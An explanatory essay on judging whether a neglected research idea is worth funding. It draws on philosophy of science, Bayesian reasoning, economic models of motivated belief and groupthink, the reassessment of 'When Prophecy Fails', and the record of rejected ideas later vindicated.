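# How to tell a well-founded high-stakes research bet from a belief its supporters need

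## What is the difference between believing an idea and betting on it?

Scientists and their funders regularly make research bets, committing money and years of work to ideas that may be false. Some important scientific advances began as bets on ideas that most specialists ignored or disliked. Other neglected ideas led nowhere, and a few kept loyal supporters long after the evidence had turned against them. Anyone choosing between long shots needs both the long-running work by philosophers of science on what makes an untested idea worth pursuing and the work by economists on why people keep beliefs that the evidence does not support.

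The choice is especially awkward when a funder meets a dozen researchers who have spent years on an idea their field neglects, and who say it matters enormously if they are right. They are intelligent and sincere, they know the standard objections, and several of them gave up better-paid work. They may have noticed something everyone else missed, or the idea may have become too important to their lives for them to let it go. Waiting for proof does not help, because without funding nobody will do the work that could provide it. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026), a short book on how scientists choose what to work on, begins with this problem. It quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who wrote that demanding a guarantee of performance before any research has started is "putting the cart before the horse".

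### Acceptance and pursuit

A funder can remove part of the difficulty by asking separately whether to accept an idea and whether to pursue it. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. Accepting a theory means treating it as true or well supported, while pursuing it means spending effort on developing and testing it, whether or not one believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, nearly everyone in the field now accepts some distinction of this sort, though not necessarily Laudan's criteria.

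Laudan needed the distinction to solve the problem of innovation. Science sets high standards for accepting a theory, and a new theory is almost always less tested and less developed than its established rival. If scientists worked only on well-supported theories, new ones would never be developed. Alfred Wegener's continental drift was once in this position, and so was John Dalton's atomic theory, which is Laudan's example. The dominant chemical theory of Dalton's day explained reactions by the tendency of elements to combine with some substances more readily than others. It had a century of successes behind it, while atomism faced serious objections. But Dalton's theory implied that substances combine in fixed ratios, so chemists could work out relative atomic weights from the weights in which elements combine. A chemist could sensibly have joined that work while still thinking the older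 theory better supported.

The criteria for pursuing a theory differ in kind from the criteria for accepting it. King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, points out that if pursuit only required a lower score on the same scale, the established theory would still score higher than its rivals and everybody would keep pursuing it. King's example is particle physics since 2012, when the Large Hadron Collider at CERN found the Higgs boson and then nothing else new. Particle physicists now work on models that are complicated, narrow and contrived, because existing machines can test them or because they try something radically different. Few would call such models likely. A result can also deserve acceptance but leave little to pursue. Fischer repeats an example from the philosopher Thomas Nickles, David Hilbert's work on the algebra of invariants, which solved a long-standing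 problem and more or less closed the subject. Nickles compares it with the discovery of the structure of DNA, which deserved acceptance too but also opened a field that was a good one for a young scientist to enter.

Laudan advised accepting the theory that has solved the most problems overall and pursuing the one that is now solving them fastest. The pursuit rule is close to useless for the funder with the neglected idea. A new idea has no record of solving problems, so the first people to work on it must have had some other reason to do so. The result also depends on the period chosen. Particle physics looks stagnant over the last decade but highly successful over the last century. Worse, the rate depends on how many people are working, so any neglected idea will look slow. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, cite general relativity, which stagnated between about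 1925 and 1955, while most physicists worked on other things, and then revived. By Laudan's rule, physicists should have avoided it during those years.

Laudan later offered a different solution with the historian Rachel Laudan in *Dominance and the Disunity of Method* (1989). They deny that the scientists in a field share one set of standards. If standards vary, some scientists can have good reason to take up a new theory while their colleagues have good reason to hold back, so the field can innovate without anyone behaving irrationally. This is less help to an individual funder, who still has to decide which of the early enthusiasts to back.

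### What makes an idea worth pursuing

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated choosing which hypothesis to test as an economic problem. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) dates his first economic model of project selection to 1879. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce explains that hypotheses come in great numbers and that testing each one takes time, energy and money, so economy should decide which to test first. A hypothesis that takes two or three days to test should come before one that takes a month, even if it seems a good deal less likely. This is safe because taking up a hypothesis "commits us to nothing"; it only puts the idea on the list of cases to be tried. In *The Uncertainty of Scientific Results*, he calls the best hypothesis the one that an inquirer can most readily refute if it is false. He considers being likely a "trifling merit"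 by comparison, since what strikes us as likely is mostly what fits our preconceptions.

Peirce allowed an exception for ideas that solid evidence already counts heavily against, where even an easy test wastes effort. He would tell a man who claimed he could turn lead into gold that he had no time to make gold. In *Economy of Research*, he also gives a rule for when to stop a study. As knowledge of a subject grows, each further gain in precision is worth less and takes more effort, so an investigator should pursue the most rewarding study only until another would yield as much for the same effort.

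All this suits a laboratory with many small questions. It is less suited to a group committed to an idea, because the ideas that people call enormously important are often slow and expensive to test. But the group can still ask, at its first meeting, which is the cheapest test that could make it give up the idea.

Duerr and Fischer develop Peirce's suggestion into a fuller scheme. They argue that anyone who judges an idea worth pursuing must answer four questions: what the benefits are, what the costs are, who is judging, and how the judge weighs the benefits against the costs. Their own answers concern knowledge, not money. The benefit of an idea is the prospect that it will become a good theory, one that is accurate and consistent, explains a lot, connects facts that had seemed unrelated and suggests further work. Its cost is the mental effort of developing it, which is smaller when the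 idea is simple, when it fits with established science, or when an analogy with a familiar subject lets researchers use methods they already have. A reasonable prospect of a good theory's virtues is enough for pursuit, while acceptance depends on the virtues a theory already has.

Their answer to the third question is the most relevant to the funder. The judge should know the science well and have no personal stake in the result. The dozen researchers probably know the science better than anyone alive, but they almost certainly have a personal stake. An outside funder is likely to be impartial but not to know the science well.

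Duerr and Fischer do not think anyone can calculate the answer. Judges have to weigh the virtues against each other, and they should check their weighting against theories they regard as outstanding, revising both the weighting and their view of those theories until the two agree. Two careful judges may still disagree without either being irrational. This method has a weakness that matters for long shots, because the models Duerr and Fischer expect judges to use are celebrated successes, such as Bohr's atom and the theories of relativity. Elegant, unifying, suggestive ideas that failed are unlikely to be included, so judges who learn from these models may overrate elegance. Only a comparison that includes the failures could show how well a given virtue predicts success.

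Fischer's later book adds something that the 2025 scheme mostly leaves out, namely experiments. A theory's promise depends heavily on whether anyone can test it, so it depends on the promise of the available tests. Fischer writes the worth of a project as its expected gain in knowledge minus its cost, and the expected gain of an experiment *E* as

EEG(*E*) = Σ p(*O*ᵢ) · EG(*O*ᵢ).

Here the *O*ᵢ are the possible outcomes, EG is what scientists would learn from each, and p is the chance of obtaining it if they run the experiment. That chance depends on whether the effect exists and whether the apparatus can detect it. A theory with no workable experiment therefore scores badly, however exciting or plausible it is. With present technology, physicists would need a collider about ten million kilometres in size to directly probe the energies at which gravity should matter for particle physics.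 Other questions about fundamental physics are far cheaper to study. For example, the equipment for measuring the magnetism of a single electron, which tests the current theory with extreme precision, is about the size of a small car.

Fischer lists several features that make an experiment promising. A clear signal, precision, directness and sensitivity to a wide range of conditions raise the expected gain, while simplicity and continuity with existing practice keep the cost down. The most useful feature for a funder is a "no-lose" design, in which we would learn something substantial from every foreseeable outcome. The search for the Higgs boson came close to this, because theorists had strong arguments that if the Large Hadron Collider did not find the particle, it would have to find some other new phenomenon in the same range of energies. Otherwise the theory would break down. A group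 has a better case if it can explain what we would learn if its idea is wrong than if it can only describe success.

The philosopher Jamie Shaw, whose objections Fischer reports, doubts that these schemes can predict much. Shaw reviewed studies that compare the scores of papers and research proposals with their later success, and found some predictive power over periods of less than five years and none over the long term. He concludes that for research without a practical deadline, the choice between projects comes down to taste. Fischer answers that basic research has its own deadlines, since a field that stops building experiments also stops training people to run them. That is a fair point about deadlines, but it does little to answer Shaw's finding about prediction, and Fischer concedes that the success of basic research is harder to foresee. The schemes are more useful for identifying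 bad proposals than for ranking good ones.

### Whether an idea is true, and why people hold it

Pursuing an idea does not require believing it, but the committed group does believe, and its belief is part of what it offers the funder. How much that belief is worth as evidence depends partly on why the group holds it. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) reviews research on motivated beliefs, which people hold partly because holding them is rewarding and not only because of the evidence. The reward can be hope, relief from anxiety, a good opinion of oneself or a place in a group. Most convictions have mixed sources, and someone with a motivated belief need not be lying, because the trade-off between evidence and reward is usually implicit. *Croyances Individuelles* (Bénabou, 2017), from lectures at the Collège de France, adds that such beliefs resist evidence but do respond to costs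 and stakes, so someone who dismisses a contrary study may reconsider when being wrong would be expensive.

An idea isn't probably false just because its supporters need it to be true. Whether it is true and why they hold it are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

Newton's belief that white light is a mixture of colours was true, and he had good evidence for it. He passed sunlight through a prism, let one part of the spectrum at a time through a hole in a screen, and found that a second prism bent different parts by different amounts. People can also have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be wrong. For decades many particle physicists expected new particles at energies not far above the Higgs boson's, because without them the known theory has to be adjusted with suspicious precision to give the Higgs its mass. This was a serious argument, but more than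 ten years of searching have turned up no such particles. The expectation now looks wrong, though a larger collider could still find them.

For beliefs that rest on reward, a thought experiment is safer to use than a historical example, because people rarely record motives they haven't noticed. The philosopher Will Fleisher, in an example that Fischer discusses, imagines a scientist called Sammy who chooses between two labs with equally viable theories and picks lab A because it is closer to a sandwich shop. Suppose the theories are rivals, and ten years later Sammy's salary, friends and reputation all depend on theory A, which she believes mainly for that reason. If theory A is true, her belief is true but owes little to the evidence. She would have been just as sure of theory B, and wrong, if the sandwich shop had been next to lab B.

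Sammy's confidence would be the same either way, so an outsider can't use it as evidence for or against theory A. The funder has to look for other evidence.

### Putting numbers on a bet

Three pieces of arithmetic make this more exact. The figures below are invented.

The expected value of a bet is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Say a project costs $1 million and is worth $50 million if the idea is right and nothing if it is wrong. With a 5 per cent chance of being right, the expected value is 0.05 × $50 million, or $2.5 million, which leaves $1.5 million after the cost. The funder should expect to lose the money nineteen times out of twenty but may still be right to spend it. (How many such losses a funder can bear is a separate question about funding long shots.) The funder has as much reason to doubt the $50 million as the 5 per cent. If the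 group can persuade the funder that success is worth a hundred times as much, a one in five thousand chance is enough to break even.

The natural starting point for an estimate like the 5 per cent is a base rate, the share of ideas of a given kind that turn out to be right. If the funder finds 200 earlier proposals of the same kind and 4 of them held up, the base rate is 2 per cent. At that probability, the example project is worth exactly what it costs.

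Evidence about this particular idea then moves the estimate. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The base rate of 4 right to 196 wrong gives prior odds of 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears when an idea is true than when it is false. Suppose an independent laboratory finds a surprising result that the group had predicted, and that this happens with 60 per cent of true ideas and 10 per cent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 6. The odds become 6 to 49, a probability of about 11 per cent, and the project's expected value after costs rises from zero to about $4.5 million.

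The same calculation applies to the group's devotion. If nine in ten groups with a true idea are this devoted, and so are nine in ten groups with a false one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that the idea is true stays at 2 per cent. How much the number of supporters counts as evidence depends on whether they judged the idea independently. If each of the twelve researchers had studied the question alone and become convinced, and this were twice as likely with a true idea as with a false one, the funder could multiply twelve 2s together to get a likelihood ratio of 4,096, which would make the idea almost certainly true. If one of them studied the question and the other eleven took that person's word for it, the ratio is only 2.

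## How can a group sustain a belief that the evidence does not support?

A group can come to share a false belief because everyone took one colleague's word for it. A dozen capable researchers can also all look at the same disappointing results and still believe for years. This happens partly because of how each of them treats unwelcome evidence, and partly because the others' behaviour changes how hard that evidence is to face.

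### Unwelcome evidence

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, is the standard account of the individual's part. Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and give it up if they can't. But wanting the conclusion affects which memories they search and how hard they look for flaws in the evidence. In one of Kunda's earlier experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference. Intelligence may not protect people much, since someone who is good at building cases can build them for more conclusions.

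Economists have looked for the same tendency with money at stake. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, summarises two experiments, one by Eil and Rao and the other by Möbius and colleagues. Both teams gave people several rounds of accurate information about how their IQ scores ranked against others', and paid them to report their beliefs about their rank honestly. Eil and Rao, who also used ratings of physical attractiveness, found that people responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires but too little to bad news. Möbius and colleagues found that people responded too little to both, especially to bad news. Some people in each experiment paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the rank was a random number unrelated to the person. Later results are more mixed. In a 2019 experiment, Alexander Coutts found that people responded to news that mattered to them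 in much the same way as to news that did not.

### Why denial spreads

Bénabou's main contribution is a model of what happens when people with this tendency depend on each other. The members of a group work on a joint project, and each chooses whether to make an effort (*e* = 1) or not (*e* = 0). Member *i* eventually receives

U = θ[αeᵢ + (1 − α)e₋ᵢ],

where θ is the value of the project, e₋ᵢ is the average effort of the others, and α is the weight of the member's own effort in the result. Early on, everybody sees the same public news about θ, which is either good or bad. They then have to live with their expectations for a while before the outcome arrives, and looking forward to success is pleasant in itself, while dreading failure is unpleasant. Bénabou calls this anticipatory utility and sets it equal to *s* times the payoff the member expects, so *s* measures how much hope and dread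 matter. After bad news, a member can accept it and stop work, or put it out of mind and carry on hopefully.

Suppose α is 0.4 and θ is −10 in the bad state, so that further work does damage, as it might in a laboratory spending its money and reputation on a method that does not work. A member who accepts the news and stops work expects −10 × 0.6 = −6 if the colleagues carry on, and 0 if they stop too. The same news is therefore worse for a realist whose colleagues are in denial.

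More invented numbers show how this can change a member's decision. Let θ be 20 in the good state, which had a 90 per cent chance before the news came. Let effort cost 2 and let *s* be 0.28. A member who carries on in the bad state loses 6, made up of 2 in effort and 4 as a share of the extra damage. If the colleagues are realists, denial replaces an expected payoff of 0 with an expected 20. The pleasure of looking forward to that is worth 0.28 × 20, or 5.6, which is slightly less than the loss of 6, so the member accepts the bad news.

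If the colleagues are in denial, a realist dreads an expected payoff of −6. A member who joins them in denial is only as confident as before the news, at 90 per cent, because people who always read the news as good learn nothing from it. That still gives an expected payoff of 17. Moving from −6 to 17 is worth 0.28 × 23, or 6.44, which is enough to make denial the better choice. The same people with the same news can therefore settle into either shared realism or shared denial, and in both cases no single member has a reason to change.

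Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Both outcomes are possible, for some values of *s*, when

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L),

where *q* is the initial chance of good news and θ_H and θ_L are the project's values in the good and bad states. The right-hand side is the damage that a member suffers from everyone else's delusion. In the example it is 6, against 3 on the left. The effect reverses if the project is still worth something to the group in the bad state. Then the others' optimism does a member good, the bad news is easier to accept, and denial limits itself. Bénabou uses this to separate useful group morale from harmful groupthink.

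The risk of shared denial is greatest when members share a fate and can't easily leave, for instance because their skills and reputations are worth little elsewhere. Specialists in a neglected idea are often in that position. Managers affect their subordinates more than their subordinates affect them, so subordinates tend to follow them into realism or denial. Bénabou also uses the model to explain why organisations protect dissenters in advance. None of this requires anyone to lie or to copy anyone's opinion. All the members have seen the evidence for themselves, so a funder who questioned them separately would get a sincere and well-informed endorsement from each.

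The evidence that real groups behave this way is circumstantial. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues, which found that mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. This suggests the managers believed in the market they were selling. But Bénabou concedes there was no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market, so the model shows how denial could spread among reasonable people, but not how often it does.

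The model also can't explain, as it stands, why anyone would cling to a belief in coming catastrophe. Its members suppress only bad news, because they enjoy hope, and a belief in catastrophe is frightening. Bénabou mentions in a footnote that people who hate disappointment might prefer to expect the worst, but considers this less relevant in practice. One could stretch the model by letting θ stand for the value of the group's work, so that evidence that the world is safe becomes the bad news because it would make years of effort pointless. But the belief would have to provide enough purpose to outweigh the dread, and the model has no term for purpose.

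The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues argue that people have a need for significance, which grows stronger after a humiliation or when they see a chance of glory. People then look for a cause that tells them how to earn significance and a group that respects them for serving it. Most of the evidence comes from political extremism. In a 2017 study of extremists in the United States, Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski found that failures at work and troubled relationships were more common among those who were violent than among those who were not. This is a correlation in a population very unlike a research group, but it suggests how a frightening belief can attract people if it gives them a part in preventing the disaster. A sense of purpose can also support hopeful beliefs, as it did for practitioners of facilitated communication, a discredited method of helping disabled people to type.

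### Who joins, who leaves and what they work on

Even if every member reasoned impartially, a funder would still see only the people who were convinced. The earlier calculation with twelve independent researchers gave a likelihood ratio of 4,096, but it left out everyone else who considered the idea. Suppose that a thousand researchers considered it, and that 2 per cent of them would find it convincing if it were true and 1 per cent if it were false. We should then expect about twenty supporters for a true idea and ten for a false one, and twelve is closer to ten. Including the 988 who were not convinced lowers the ratio to about 0.18, so the twelve supporters are now evidence *against* the idea. Unfortunately, nobody keeps a list of the people who considered an idea and were not convinced.

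A group's average confidence can also rise because doubters leave. Suppose a group has ten members, five of them 90 per cent sure of the idea and five 50 per cent sure, for an average of 70 per cent. If an experiment fails and the five doubters leave, the average rises to 90 per cent, although nobody has become more confident. An outsider could easily conclude that the failure had strengthened the members' belief. The group has also lost the people who were most likely to object next time.

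A false idea can also collect a large literature of competent arguments in its favour and hardly any against it. Supporters may spend months looking for the flaw in a result that contradicts their belief and accept one that supports it the same day. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, suggest an innocent reason for this: research takes time, so people stop searching once they have an appealing result that makes a good story. They add that research on a policy may attract people who care a great deal about it. Meanwhile, outsiders who think an idea is hopeless rarely spend a year writing a careful refutation.

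### Do researchers find what they hope to find?

Experiments on peer review give fairly direct evidence that researchers judge work partly by its conclusion. Borjas and Breznau describe a classic experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues, who sent psychologists one of two versions of a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher well-being. Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to assess a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups, and the researchers rated its design more highly when the conclusion was left-liberal. The versions were assigned at random, so the conclusion itself probably caused the difference in ratings.

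It is harder to show that researchers' preferences affect their results. Borjas and Breznau tried with data from an earlier project, in which Breznau and other colleagues had given 71 teams the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The 158 researchers had said beforehand whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

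According to Borjas and Breznau, the teams that favoured immigration found more positive effects. After adjustments for team size, discipline and experience, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams equalled the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the estimates. Five choices of method accounted for about two-thirds of this gap, including whether a team measured immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals. Borjas and Breznau explain that the original project found no such effect because its analysis held the choice of method constant, and a team's preference would affect its results through that choice.

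This evidence may not hold up. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, and the unadjusted averages hardly differ. The large gap appears only after an adjustment for the researchers' disciplines. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) traces the gap to the way Borjas and Breznau coded those disciplines, which effectively removed four teams whose 80 estimates went against the hypothesis. If a team is the only one in its category, the adjustment absorbs its whole result, and the team no longer affects the estimate for ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl put the four teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the original project's outcome measure and weights.

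Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and that their conclusions need no correction. Each side has many supporting analyses. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 variants of their models and found a significant effect, at the lenient 10 per cent level, in 88 per cent of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found none in 81 of them, according to an extract in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. The totals differ so much because each pair decided which variations were reasonable.

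A result this sensitive to the coding of four teams is weak evidence that ideology biases findings. The original project still shows that competent teams can get opposite answers to the same question from the same data, so a group that badly wanted a particular answer would not need to falsify anything to find it.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

The most famous evidence that groups cling to failed beliefs is a 1956 book, *When Prophecy Fails*, by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area, believed extraterrestrials had told her that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers just before it. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers.

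In the book's account, the group made little effort to recruit anyone before the date and turned most reporters away. When no saucer came, Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members then began contacting the newspapers themselves, as the authors had predicted. The authors believed that the failure caused cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts, and that the believers reduced it by trying to convince other people. The story was vivid, and the theory became one of the best known in psychology. Some New Testament scholars used it to explain why the early Christians began to preach after the crucifixion.

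In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time, and found that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin had been receiving messages to spread the news since April. In August, Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her two main followers, sent a warning to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, none printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. The researchers' own notes record Martin's trouble with the police over her work with high-school students. Kelly also quotes a note in which Riecken mentions "a great deal of proselytizing". This is weaker evidence, because Riecken wrote it on 18 December, when the saucers had already failed to arrive once.

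The researchers also interfered much more than they admitted. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he played along. On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead answered with a clear statement of motivated belief: "I've cut every bridge," he said, and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. This rationalisation, now famous in social psychology, therefore came just after Riecken had rejected Martin's first explanation and then encouraged her to continue.

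Kelly's claim that the belief quickly died is partly right. The group broke up, and the twenty-four volumes of Martin's later teachings that her followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy or the new message. Kelly also says Martin recanted, but the evidence for this is weaker. She told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Both remarks sound more like reinterpretations of the prophecy than admissions of error. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian, the other main follower, ever formally recanted, and the couple later went to Latin America with Martin to study more alien messages.

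The historian Aaron Gulyas raises a similar objection in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025). He finds Kelly's focus on recruiting narrow, since the leaders' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure, and doubts that flaws in one study do much damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance. Kelly's paper answers the first point. Belief in aliens and psychic messages was common in these circles before Martin's prophecy, and the 1956 study tested whether people would keep believing in the prophecy itself. The disagreement is largely over whether the belief in question is the flood prophecy, which Martin's followers gave up, or the existence of aliens, which the leaders still believed in.

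Other groups have mostly not behaved as the book predicts. Kelly lists studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i sect and the Jehovah's Witnesses, and failed prophecies did not lead to more recruiting in any of them. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) had already criticised the book because nobody could replicate its findings, but agreed that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. In Melton's view, a prophecy is only one part of a larger set of beliefs and friendships, and members save it by deciding that it came true on a spiritual level. For example, the Universal Link, a network of mediums, expected a visible cosmic event by Christmas 1967. Nothing happened, and a year later one of the mediums explained that the event had been a great release of spiritual energy.

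Kelly (2025) disagrees in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, arguing that the literature overstates how often groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that dissolve. Even in the published case studies, the most common outcome is that the group ends. Two of Melton's five examples of survival fell apart immediately, another lost many of its members, and the fate of a fourth cannot be verified. Groups that took their prophecy from a widely accepted source such as the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's personal revelations.

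If Kelly is right, clear failure is more dangerous to a group than most educated people assume. But researchers seldom say in advance when their programme would count as having failed. Its failures tend to be ambiguous, and each can look like a reason to try a better instrument or a larger sample. A group that commits to a specific result by a specific date gives up much of this protection from clear failure, so funders have good reason to ask for both.

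### What a motive proves

If a funder becomes sure that a group needs its idea to be true, the group's endorsement is weak evidence for the idea, like Sammy's confidence in theory A. The funder should then return to the estimate that the other evidence supports, but not go below it. This holds even if the members picked the idea for its rewards from a field of mostly false ones, because a properly chosen base rate already accounts for the false ones.

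The discount applies to whatever outsiders have to take on trust, such as unpublished results or an assurance that no unfavorable analyses were dropped. It doesn't apply to a proof or a public dataset, because anyone can check those without knowing why the group wanted the result. Most arguments are somewhere in between. A funder may be able to follow each step but still be unable to tell whether the group has left out an important objection. In that case, the group's motive is a good reason to pay someone else to look for one.

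Critics have motives too. A scientist whose career rests on the established theory has reasons to dismiss its rival, and someone who would rather not worry has reasons to dismiss a warning. Kelly, an independent scholar, had something to gain from overturning a famous book. But he has posted redacted copies of the archive documents online, so readers who distrust his motives can check what Riecken wrote.

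## How often do rejected ideas turn out to be right?

A funder who gives no weight to a group's confidence still needs a base rate, and the 2 per cent in the earlier example was invented. No real figure exists for rejected ideas in general. People remember the rejected ideas that later succeeded and forget most of the others. The rate also depends on the kind of rejection. A paper that one journal declines and a theory that a whole field ridicules are both rejected ideas, but there is no reason to expect them to succeed equally often.

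Stories about vindicated outsiders show that specialists sometimes reject correct ideas, but the funder needs to know how often rejected ideas are correct. The two rates can be very different. Suppose specialists dismiss 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are true, and immediately accept another 10 true ideas. They have dismissed half of all the true ideas, but an idea they dismissed has only a 1 per cent chance of being true. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a post on a University of Richmond blog, likewise warns that even if the scientific establishment occasionally ridicules a great idea, it doesn't follow that the people it ridicules have great ideas.

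A few people have collected rejected ideas that failed. According to Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*, the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan gathered hundreds of examples of "paradoxers", people whose views on science and mathematics differed from general opinion. The online list *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists* covers beliefs held by great scientists since 1900 that their contemporaries thought misguided and that never caught on. Neither collection shows how often rejected ideas fail, because nobody knows how many similar ideas the collectors missed.

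The odds that a rejected idea is right also depend on who rejected it. In Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguishes the specialists on a question from researchers in the broader field. Some of his readers were sure their doctors had told them that depression was a simple serotonin deficiency, but a doctor's explanation can differ from what the people who study serotonin believe. Someone who contradicts the doctor may be agreeing with the specialists, and an idea the specialists share is much more likely to be right than one they have examined and dismissed.

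### Lists of vindicated ideas

The best-documented list covers work that won Nobel prizes. For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009), Campanario searched Nobel lectures, autobiographies and interviews for laureates' accounts of resistance to the work that later won them the prize. He found 19 laureates who met resistance from other scientists and 24 who met it from journal editors or referees.

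Some of these rejections were plain misjudgements. In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health for money to test whether researchers could target a chosen gene in mammalian cells. The reviewers refused because they thought DNA introduced into a cell had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. By 1984 Capecchi had good evidence that it could, and when he applied again, the reviewers began their reply by saying they were glad he hadn't followed their advice.

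Other cases are much milder. *Nature* turned down Hans Krebs's paper on the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells obtain energy, because it already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks. Another journal printed the paper within two months. Referees rejected a paper by Baruch Blumberg on the cause of viral hepatitis partly because it proposed another candidate virus when there were already many. That was a sensible argument from a base rate, since most of the candidates had to be wrong, but Blumberg's was right.

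Campanario warns that his sample is unsystematic and that the results do not generalise to all laureates. More than 500 people had won the three science prizes by then, so his accounts cover fewer than one in ten. The share who met resistance could be much higher, because many laureates may never have written about it. But even if every laureate had written about it, we would know nothing about the thousands of scientists who met the same resistance and did not win a Nobel prize.

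Popular lists are less careful. William Beaty, a research engineer, compiled a list, widely shared online, of scientists who were supposedly ridiculed and later vindicated. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), Alexander checked the first ten entries. He fully accepted two: astronomers had ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about the role of electrically charged gas in space for about thirty years, and geologists had scorned J Harlen Bretz's claim that an enormous flood shaped part of Washington State. Alexander gave half a point each to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, who had a famous opponent but also distinguished supporters, and to Ernst Chladni, whose work on meteorites won most people over within about ten years.

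The other six did not fit. Svante Arrhenius's examiners thought little of his thesis on charged particles in solution, for example, but leading chemists soon competed to work with him. Robert Bakker learned that dinosaurs were warm-blooded from his own professor at Yale. Even according to the list, nobody had ridiculed Francis Crick and James Watson. Alexander concluded that only about a third of the ten fitted the story. Most of the scientists faced doubt only briefly, kept their colleagues' respect for other work, or belonged to a sizeable minority.

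Beaty posted a reply, and a reader who recommended it in the comments picked out two mistakes by Alexander, who had taken the first ten names in alphabetical order and had confused the Doppler effect in light with the one in sound. The complaint about Doppler is fair, because Beaty's entry says that physicists resisted Doppler's claim about light until 1868, and Alexander answered it with an experiment involving a trumpet on a train. If the entry is right, the score rises from three out of ten to four. The alphabetical order matters less. Ten names is a small sample, but an arbitrary sample tests a list's accuracy better than its ten strongest cases would. Beaty does not think that most outsiders are right. In a guest editorial for the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, which publishes fringe research, Beaty (2024) calls legitimate frontier researchers a minority beside a large population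 of "True Believers" and says that no method exists for telling them apart.

Alexander then argues that scientific consensus is almost always the best available guide to the truth. His evidence is mainly personal. Whenever he thought he was defying a consensus, he turned out to be wrong, slightly ahead of a trend, or mistaken about what scientists believed. For instance, he once thought scientists were ignoring the unreliability of published results, until a poll in *Nature* found that 90 per cent of them saw a crisis and 3 per cent did not. He admits that this defence of consensus is hard to falsify, because one can always describe a past error as science correcting itself.

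### Do ideas fail because scientists reject them?

The philosopher Laura Gradowski draws a very different lesson from the success stories. In *Fringe Theories* (2024), she argues that scientists should be more tolerant of even the wildest theories, because intolerance has repeatedly delayed important research. One of her less familiar examples is birds' ability to sense the Earth's magnetic field. Researchers proposed it in the nineteenth century, and the biologist August Weismann dismissed it as absurd in *Nature* in 1879. Over the following decades, experimenters found no response to magnets, nobody could suggest a mechanism, and birds turned out to navigate by the sun and stars. In 1966, Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel used electric coils to shift the magnetic field around European robins, and the robins changed the direction of their migratory activity to match.

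By 1960 the sceptics had quite good evidence against the theory, so prejudice alone doesn't explain why they rejected it. The case does show that a theory can seem discredited for most of a century and still be true.

Gradowski uses "tolerance" to mean letting other people investigate a theory without interference. Like pursuit in Laudan's sense, this does not require belief. She also argues that tolerance costs little, because fringe researchers usually pay for their own work. If so, a few successes are enough to justify it, however many failures there are. A funder paying for the work needs a higher success rate. Tolerance can also do harm when it turns into belief. Gradowski herself mentions the South African government under Thabo Mbeki, which took seriously the theory that no virus causes AIDS. By mainstream accounts, antiretroviral drugs might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives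 if it had not.

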